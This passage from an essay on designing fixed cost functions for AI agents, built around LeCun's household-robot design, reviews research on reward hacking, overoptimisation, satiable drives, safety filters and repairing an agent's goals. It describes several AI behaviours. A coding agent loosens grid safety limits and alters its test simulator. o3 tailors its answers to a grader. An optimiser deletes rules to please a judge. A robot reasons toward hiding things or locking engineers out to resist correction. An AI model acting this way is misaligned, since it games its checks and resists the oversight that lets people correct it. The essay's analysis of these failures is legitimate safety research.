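Suppose p is one in a million, b is 1 per cent and v is 50 per cent. The objective then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short book. That is much longer than a list of eight drives, but engineers could manage it. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. The formula gives numbers that large only if safe outcomes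 are almost unimaginably rare.

Their basic theorem also assumes that the agent can't use what it learns about whether one outcome is good to judge any other. Human preferences work very differently, since someone who objects to drugging one patient will object to drugging the next. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The theorems are best read as describing how an agent's competence could lead to catastrophe, without establishing how great the danger is.

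Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with an imperfect objective can do better than no agent if its abilities are limited enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The animal that examines 100 foods is an example.

### Where a designed cost is likely to fail

These results suggest that a cost function written by hand and then held fixed is most likely to fail where the agent can produce the cue more easily than the thing the cue stands for. For example, playing a film of a smiling family takes much less effort than making a family happy. The curious agent with a remote control and the rats both fit this prediction.

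Pornography fits this pattern only partly, since it is easy to get but does not seem to have replaced partners on a large scale. One reason may be that people also want company and affection. Having eight drives might protect a robot in a similar way, unless one easy plan satisfied several of them at once, as drugging people does in Byrnes's example.

Exaggeration may be more dangerous than the animal cases suggest. Herring gull chicks peck less at rods that are too thick or too thin, and people like a drink less once it gets too sweet. A hand-written term has a peak like this only if someone writes it in. The simplest version of the joy term would always increase with the rating, even if no real face could produce that rating.

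Drives for things that are useful only as a means can also misfire. Small rewards for such things helped Singh, Lewis and Barto's agents to learn. But *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that rewarding a means even slightly can make an agent abandon its real goal. Suppose a robot gets 100 points for tidying a house, which takes 1,000 steps, so it averages 0.1 points per step. If it also gets 1 point for each step it spends on its charger, it will get ten times as many points by never leaving the charger. This depends on the real goal taking a long time and on the smaller reward never running out, so a hunger drive that stopped giving points once the battery was full would be safer.

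### How search power matters

A stronger search should make misfires more frequent and more extreme. The images that excited monkeys' neurons and the planners that exploited errors in their world models both support this. Mayflies and jewel beetles show that an animal can also come across a false cue by chance.

The best measurements come from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores correspond to real quality early in training, but strong optimisation pushes the language model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data. The scores for these answers depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

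Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most:

σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K measures how far the trained model departs from the original, M is the number of comparisons between answers in the data, p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ is how much answers vary in quality. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this limit. Only more data can, and it does so very slowly. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit from 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations.

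Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern using a large reward model instead of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, and the predicted relationship explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

A hand-written cost function has no such data set, but the situations its designers considered play much the same role. If they freeze the cost function, the number of situations considered stops growing, while better hardware lets the planner search further every year. The analogy is loose, because a well-chosen rule can cover far more situations than one comparison does.

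These laws may also fail for more capable models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which reports earlier experiments of this type, notes that its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The later versions of o3 are closer to being able to, since they changed their behaviour according to what they believed a grader wanted.

### What testing misses

Tests can reveal a misfire only if they include the situation that causes it. In the sweetness example, every test below 10 gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Selection had the same limitation, since it could not correct how gull chicks respond to unnaturally red bills that they never encountered.

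A realistic test can also end too early. The checkerspot butterflies at Schneider's Meadow did better on plantain for more than 20 years, until grazing stopped. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* similarly notes that when an algorithm changes its surroundings, tests before deployment can miss harms that appear only after the surroundings start to respond.

An agent might also interfere with the tests. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs software for a power grid and earns rewards for keeping outages low and passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

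Many misfires are easy to find. Researchers quickly noticed that noise distracts curious agents, and anyone who watched the boat-racing agent could see it going round in circles. Testing should catch failures that appear early and are easy to recognize. It is least useful for failures that require unusual abilities, take years to appear or look like success.

### Why a broken link leaves the cost satisfied

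Suppose LeCun's critic predicts that keeping patients on a morphine drip will produce a joy rating of 9, and the rating is 9. The critic has no error to correct, so if the robot learns anything, it learns that the plan works.

Contraception supports this prediction well, but diet drinks support it less well because the gut never sends the signal that normally follows a sweet taste. An agent may detect that something is missing if it has a later signal like this one, but that signal is also only a cue and can fail in the same way.

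Contraception differs from the morphine drip in who is harmed. The couple get what they want, and only their reproductive fitness is reduced. If a robot satisfies its cost function without serving its designers' purpose, people are harmed. Contraception is therefore good evidence of how a drive can be satisfied without serving its purpose, but poor evidence of how bad the results would be.

### Evolution as a model for AI design

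Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use food and contraception as examples in their 2025 book about AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). One of their main arguments, as Hanson (2025) paraphrases it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, is that we can predict little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing what process shaped it. Somebody who knew only that natural selection had shaped humans would have struggled to predict ice cream, sucralose or contraception. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large once they could make Oreos and Doritos.

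The argument from unpredictability is weaker if we know the drive as well as the process that shaped it. A biologist who knew that people like sugar and fat could have roughly predicted ice cream. LeCun's designers would know their robot's drives because they would have written them. They could probably predict how a battery term would misfire, but would have much more trouble with a joy term that depended on a trained network.

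The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes the comparison with evolution. His *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) argues that people do not pursue reproductive fitness mainly because their ancestors had no concept of it, so evolution had nothing to attach a reward to. Modern AI systems learn about human values during training, so developers can reward them for acting on those values.

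This is a strong point about language models, though a model that has learned what people want may also have learned what its grader rewards. It helps LeCun's design less. A robot's world model might eventually develop a good concept of human welfare, but engineers would have to write a permanent cost function before knowing where in the model that concept would appear.

Byrnes objects to a different part of the comparison. In a 2021 essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argued that people are more likely to write a learning algorithm themselves than to find one through a blind search like evolution's. AI developers would then take the role of evolution, the program's code would correspond to the genome, and its training would correspond to a single lifetime of learning.

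If Byrnes is right, food is a better model for LeCun's robot than contraception is, at least as evidence about exaggeration and substitution. The robot would not come from a process of selection, so the gap between people and evolution matters less than how people respond to their own drives, and they pursue sweetness with great ingenuity. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik's later proposal would make the gap between people and evolution relevant again, because it uses simulated evolution to produce the fixed part of the agent.

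Another objection is that today's AI has no drives at all. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes evolved drives as stand-ins for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen argues that language models have no such drives and take their goals from users' prompts, so they have no motive to dominate people or preserve themselves. Even if this is right about language models, it doesn't apply to LeCun's agent, which would have hunger and pain by design.

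Designers have advantages over natural selection. They can think about situations that have never happened, test thousands of cost functions in simulation and fix a fault in days. A brewery apparently rescued the jewel beetles by changing a bottle, whereas urban moths seem to have needed many generations just to become less likely to reach a lamp. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually correct a failure once they know about it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

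Natural selection shaped drives by their effects on actual survival and reproduction, over huge numbers of lives. Robot designers lack that advantage. They have to judge a robot's behaviour by test scores or ratings, which are proxies too, and may have only a few months to do so. Once the robot is in use, its surroundings may also change faster than any animal's did, partly because the robot is changing them.

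Animals of the same species also vary, which is how some populations escape a trap. A million robots with the same immutable cost would lack that variation, so if one found an easy way to satisfy it, the same trick would probably work for all the others.

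## Ways to keep a fixed cost from misfiring

A hungry animal eats until it is full and then does something else. The joy term in the imagined household robot never lets the robot stop, because a higher rating always means a lower cost. A designer could instead give the term a set point, a level at which it is satisfied, and make the cost grow with the distance from it:

cost = (h − h*)²

Here h is the predicted joy rating and h* is the set point. The table rescores the robot's four evening plans with a set point of 5 and adds a fifth.

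| Plan | Rating | Cost if more is always better, −h | Cost with a set point, (h − 5)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a family cook dinner | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Play a film of smiling faces | 8 | −8 | 9 |
| Keep patients on a morphine drip | 9 | −9 | 16 |
| Edit the film until the rating stops rising | 10 | −10 | 25 |
| Play the film with a dimmer picture | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The edited film has the lowest cost under the first rule and the highest under the second, so a set point works well against exaggeration. It does little to prevent substitution, because the dimmed film satisfies the term just as well as dinner does and takes less effort.

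A set point is also an odd target for other people's joy. If a birthday party rates 9, the cost is 16, and the robot can lower it by spoiling the party. The designer could penalise only ratings below 5, but then all five plans would tie.

Set points suit a battery better, though a robot that is unsure of its supply may still seek more charge than it needs. The expected squared distance from a set point is the squared distance between the average charge and the set point, plus the variance. A robot that expects its charge to be on target, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an expected cost of 100. It can reduce this cost by hoarding spare batteries, which make its charge less variable. Halving the standard deviation lowers the cost by 75 and removing the rest lowers it by only 25, so a small cost for effort would eventually stop the hoarding.

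A limited appetite should also make gambles less attractive. In a discussion of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a 2026 essay by Byrnes, one commenter argued that a risk-averse AI would rarely attempt a takeover because it would prefer a modest but certain gain. Byrnes replied that if such an AI expected people to fail to stop another dangerous AI, it might see staying under human control as the bigger risk.

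### Tests of satiable agents

The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built satiation into reinforcement learning by defining reward as the reduction of a drive. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports that they proved seeking this reward is equivalent to seeking physiological stability. An animal can't gain by making itself hungry to eat again, because it loses as much reward getting hungry as it gets back by eating.

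Metoyer tested whether such a reward is safe from exploitation. Agents in a simple game had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which earned them up to 1 point. They also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75. Relieving the needs could therefore never earn more than 0.75 points in total.

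Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. The best strategy was to use it once or twice and still go to the goal. But agents with the reset action learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They learned a second game in none of 20 runs, compared with all 20 without the action. They kept their needs low and otherwise acted almost at random until time ran out.

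In one version of the first game, Metoyer also compared different rewards and prices.

| What the agent had | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Reward for the task only | 11 of 20 |
| Needs, without a reset action | 20 of 20 |
| Needs, with a free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Needs, with a reset costing 0.01 points | 3 of 20 |
| Needs, with a reset costing 0.1 points | 20 of 20 |

The needs helped the agent a great deal until it could satisfy them directly. Penalizing the reset fixed the problem, but only because Metoyer knew which action to penalize. Making the reward function immutable would not have helped, because the reset changed only the function's inputs. The agents were small and learned by trial and error, and a good planner might have found the better strategy.

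Language models can also overshoot a bounded goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep a number near a target for 100 steps. The number fell by 1 per step on average, and the model chose how much to add. Each unit added earned 1 point, but whenever the number was more than 10 from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance from the target. If the number was 12 above the target, adding 5 would earn 5 points but raise the penalty from 120 to 170.

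The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then pushed a number far past its target or neglected one of two targets. They could wait for a number to fall when it was the only one they had to manage, but not when there were two. *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* reports that they usually did not recover once they had slipped into pursuing one goal. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. They also only read about the rewards, without being trained on the task. Still, they saw the penalties at every step, so including a limit in the goal does not guarantee that an agent will keep to it.

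### Several checks instead of one

LeCun's cost is a weighted sum of several terms, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes as the traditional way to give an AI more than one goal. But a very high score on one term can make up for a terrible score on another. For example, if the robot judges people's joy by adding up scores for their faces, their voices and what they tell it the next day, a very high score for their faces could make up for a terrible score for what they tell it.

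| Plan | Faces | Voices | Next day | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with dinner | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Play the film | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |

A robot that goes by the average plays the film, and one that goes by the lowest score helps with dinner.

Byrnes has proposed a similar rule for whole plans. *Reward Function Design* (2025) repeats his example of an AI that makes paperclips. The AI scores each plan on whether there will be lots of paperclips and on whether humans will remain in control, then picks one that does well on both. The second test applies to the whole course of the plan, so an AI could not pass it by taking control now and handing it back later.

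Extra checks help most when they fail on different plans. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of bad plans and their errors are unrelated, only 0.1 per cent of bad plans will pass all three, compared with 10 per cent if they all miss the same plans. Every term in LeCun's cost is computed from the same internal state, so an error in perception could make them all wrong. *Gubernaut* (2026) raises this objection to using one language model to supervise another, and proposes a controller written in ordinary code instead. Even when the checks' errors are unrelated, a thorough search can still find bad plans that pass, since 1,000 out of a million would get through.

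Relying on a single check can go badly wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system that rewrote an AI agent's instructions to make it agree more often with an AI judge. One of the judge's labels was reversed, so the agent lost marks for correctly pointing out missing tax clauses. The system responded by deleting the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

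One remedy is to keep a measure hidden from the optimiser. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an AI looks for ways to fix faults in other models. It tries to improve three to five measures of each fault, and the human researchers then test its method on a measure it has never seen. A designer could test a robot's cost in the same way. But if engineers revise the cost every time it fails the hidden test, they will gradually fit it to that test too.

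None of this necessarily rules out the morphine drip, because the patients look and sound happy and may thank the robot the next day. To catch a broken link, a check has to measure something other than joy, such as whether the patients are free to leave.

### Caution in unfamiliar states

A robot can also avoid trouble by staying away from situations it does not understand. Engineers sometimes give robots a safety filter, which uses a world model to predict where an action will lead. The filter allows the action if the robot could still avoid failure from there, and otherwise substitutes the safest action available.

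The filter can only be as reliable as its world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a certain forbidden area. The model predicted that on entering the area, the car would jump to a safe place.

The UNISafe method trains several networks to predict the next state. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones, and the filter treats too large a difference as a failure to be avoided. The researchers set the threshold using recordings they had kept out of training, so that differences in familiar situations would rarely exceed it.

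They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They ran each filter on 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Avoids known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with noise also counted as unfamiliar | 54% | 18% | 28% |

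UNISafe cut failures by about half compared with no filter. It also overrode the robot about 38 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the simpler filter. The last row shows why it matters to separate ignorance from noise, as with the curious agents and the television. A filter that doesn't separate them is slightly safer, but the robot gets much less done.

The threshold matters too. In the car simulation, UNISafe correctly classified 93 per cent of safe states and 95 per cent of unsafe ones. With a slightly looser threshold, it identified only 43 per cent of unsafe states. With a slightly stricter one, it identified barely more unsafe states than the original 95 per cent and misclassified more safe ones.

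The method also worked on a real robot arm playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had knocked the tower over, and it fell less often with UNISafe than with the simpler filter. But a 20 per cent failure rate with blocks would be unacceptable in a robot that works near people. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee safety and that a world model can also be wrong about familiar situations.

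*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that adjusts as the robot works. The filter compares the world model's predictions with what the robot then observes, and uses recent errors to estimate how wrong the next prediction could be. It then judges each action by the worst state within that range. The robot therefore becomes more cautious when its predictions keep failing, but only after it has made some errors.

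These filters deal mainly with errors in the world model. They can also help with a faulty cost while the situation is new, as inverse reward design does with lava, but they no longer help once a robot has played the film every evening for a month and the situation is familiar. Caution also conflicts with curiosity, one of the drives on LeCun's list, which would lower the cost of the situations that the filter avoids. Seo and colleagues suggest rewarding exploration according to their measure of uncertainty, to improve the world model. A designer could let the robot explore in a laboratory and make it cautious in people's homes.

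### Repairing an immutable cost

Engineers usually discover that a reward is faulty by watching an agent exploit it. They then rewrite the reward and try again, as *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes. LeCun wants the cost to be immutable to prevent drift and tampering, but that would also prevent engineers from correcting it once the robot was in use.

An obvious compromise is to let authorised engineers, but not the agent, change the agent's cost, though the agent may try to stop them. Suppose the robot plays its film every evening, for a cost of −8, and predicts that engineers will make it help with dinner instead, for −5. Over 30 evenings, its present cost function gives −240 for keeping the film and −150 for accepting the repair. Because it minimises cost, the robot has a reason to hide the film or lock the door.

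Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, compares an agent resisting repairs to its desires to someone in the middle of a long campaign to prevent nuclear war. He will refuse a meditation course that would make him content with the world as it is, because he wants the campaign to succeed. Byrnes considers this resistance a strong default but not inevitable. People often welcome changes in their desires as they get older, so an agent could have other desires that made it accept repairs. Designers would have to build in those desires from the start.

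A robot that is unsure what people want has more reason to accept correction. In a comment on the December 2025 essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes lists several obstacles to building in this uncertainty. One, called "fully updated deference", is that an agent has no further reason to let people correct it once it believes it has learned all it can about their wishes. Another is working out which parts of a learned world model represent people or their values.

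Byrnes's 2026 essay describes a deeper dilemma for an AI that learns what is good from a system of labels. If the AI keeps learning from the labels, it will eventually reach situations where they no longer match what its designers intended, and it will learn the wrong thing. If it stops learning from them, what it learned earlier will gradually lose its meaning as its understanding of the world keeps changing.

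LeCun's design has both problems. The critic keeps learning from the intrinsic cost, so it will learn that cost's faults too. A joy detector that engineers train and then freeze has the second problem. Byrnes finds both options uncomfortable, but if forced to choose, he mostly prefers to keep learning and leave values open to change, because people already live that way.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes arranging an agent's rules and goals in layers, with immutable safety rules at the top and the agent's mission, its owner's goals and its current task below them. The agent may adopt a new goal on its own only if the change is limited, measurable and reversible and gives it no new permissions. Larger changes need the owner's approval.

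This seems better than making everything immutable, provided the top layer is short and simple. "Stop when someone presses this button" is easier to get permanently right than "make people happy". But a mistake in the top layer would still be permanent, and the owner of a robot that seems to be working well may see no need to repair it.

### Overriding a drive

Dieters can refuse a cake without changing their drives. Unlike someone on semaglutide, they may be as hungry as ever. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who have never taken an addictive drug and avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would trigger a strong innate reward, but they act on their learned judgement that taking it is bad. Some people with an addiction go further and take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

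LeCun's critic could do some of this. Suppose eating cake has an intrinsic cost of −5 now and leads to a stomach ache with a cost of 8 later. A well-trained critic adds the 8 and gets a total of 3, so the agent leaves the cake alone. This works because pain is also part of the fixed cost. But the morphine drip has a cost of −9 now and another −9 later, so the critic makes it look even better.

A critic that learns only to predict the fixed cost can therefore weigh one drive against another, or the present against the future, but it cannot take into account anything that the fixed cost will never register. The same may be true of people. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes claims that even desires for compassion and justice come directly or indirectly from innate drives. If so, dieters succeed because they also want to be healthy or admired, and a robot would likewise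 need drives that could outweigh one that misfires.

A critic might also override the fixed cost by mistake, if it had not yet learned how much that cost favours the film. This error would be useful, but one evening with the film would correct it, and a planner that scores imagined states might correct it without watching the film.

People who refuse to try a cigarette are deliberately protecting a useful error. A robot could do the same, which would be welcome if its present judgement were good, but would otherwise keep it from experiences that might correct that judgement. Programmers would also find it harder to predict an agent that overrides its drives, and an agent that takes the equivalent of naltrexone has tampered with its own cost.

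### Learning that switches on and off

Byrnes thinks people have a mechanism that LeCun's design lacks, a learned detector that sits between the senses and the innate reward. An innate reward can make the sight of a large spider unpleasant, but it cannot directly detect a spider that is out of view. If the brain learned only from this reward, people would learn to stop the unpleasant feeling by closing their eyes. In his proposal, the learned detector can respond to the mere thought of a spider nearby and produce a real unpleasant feeling.

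He suggests that compassion works similarly. Faces, voices and touch trigger simple inborn detectors, which teach a learned detector to recognise people. The learned detector can respond when the inborn ones are inactive, but it learns only while they are active. This is why someone can feel sorry for a stranger in another country and does not gradually learn to stop.

This is a clever compromise between freezing a detector and letting it learn from everything. In a robot, it might keep the drive to care about people from weakening during long evenings without them. It would not protect the robot from a film of smiling faces, which would trigger the inborn detectors and switch on the learning. Byrnes's account of the brain is still a hypothesis, and he says it needs much more experimental evidence.

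### What remains unsolved for social drives

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that when a reward depends only on outward behaviour, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. The late version of o3 had learned something similar about broken promises. Byrnes therefore wants rewards that depend partly on what the AI is thinking. He calls LeCun's treatment of the intrinsic cost "cursory and flawed", but credits him with having a proposal at all.

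Byrnes's 2026 essay considers two human drives as models. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy, and Approval Reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend thinks well of you. They roughly correspond to empathy and praise on LeCun's list. Sympathy Reward alone leads back to the morphine drip. In people, Approval Reward counters this by making them proud of being honest and of respecting what others want.

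Byrnes sees several unsolved problems:

- The AI has to care about the right things. It might be indifferent to people, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
- Human honesty may depend partly on the chance of getting caught, and a very powerful AI could make that chance negligible. Byrnes thinks pride in honesty can survive without it, but only under the right conditions.
- Too much sympathy leads to the drip and too little has no effect. Nobody knows the right amount.
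- Programmers would have to find the AI's concepts of human emotions and label them, and the labels could go out of date as the AI learned.

Byrnes currently favours an AI that dislikes being confused and takes pride in working out the truth and telling people. It would study the dangers of advanced AI and advise people on what to do, but leave the decisions to them. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though he thinks the alternatives are worse. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he says he is strongly concerned that Approval Reward won't work in a human-level AI, but has no proof that it can't.
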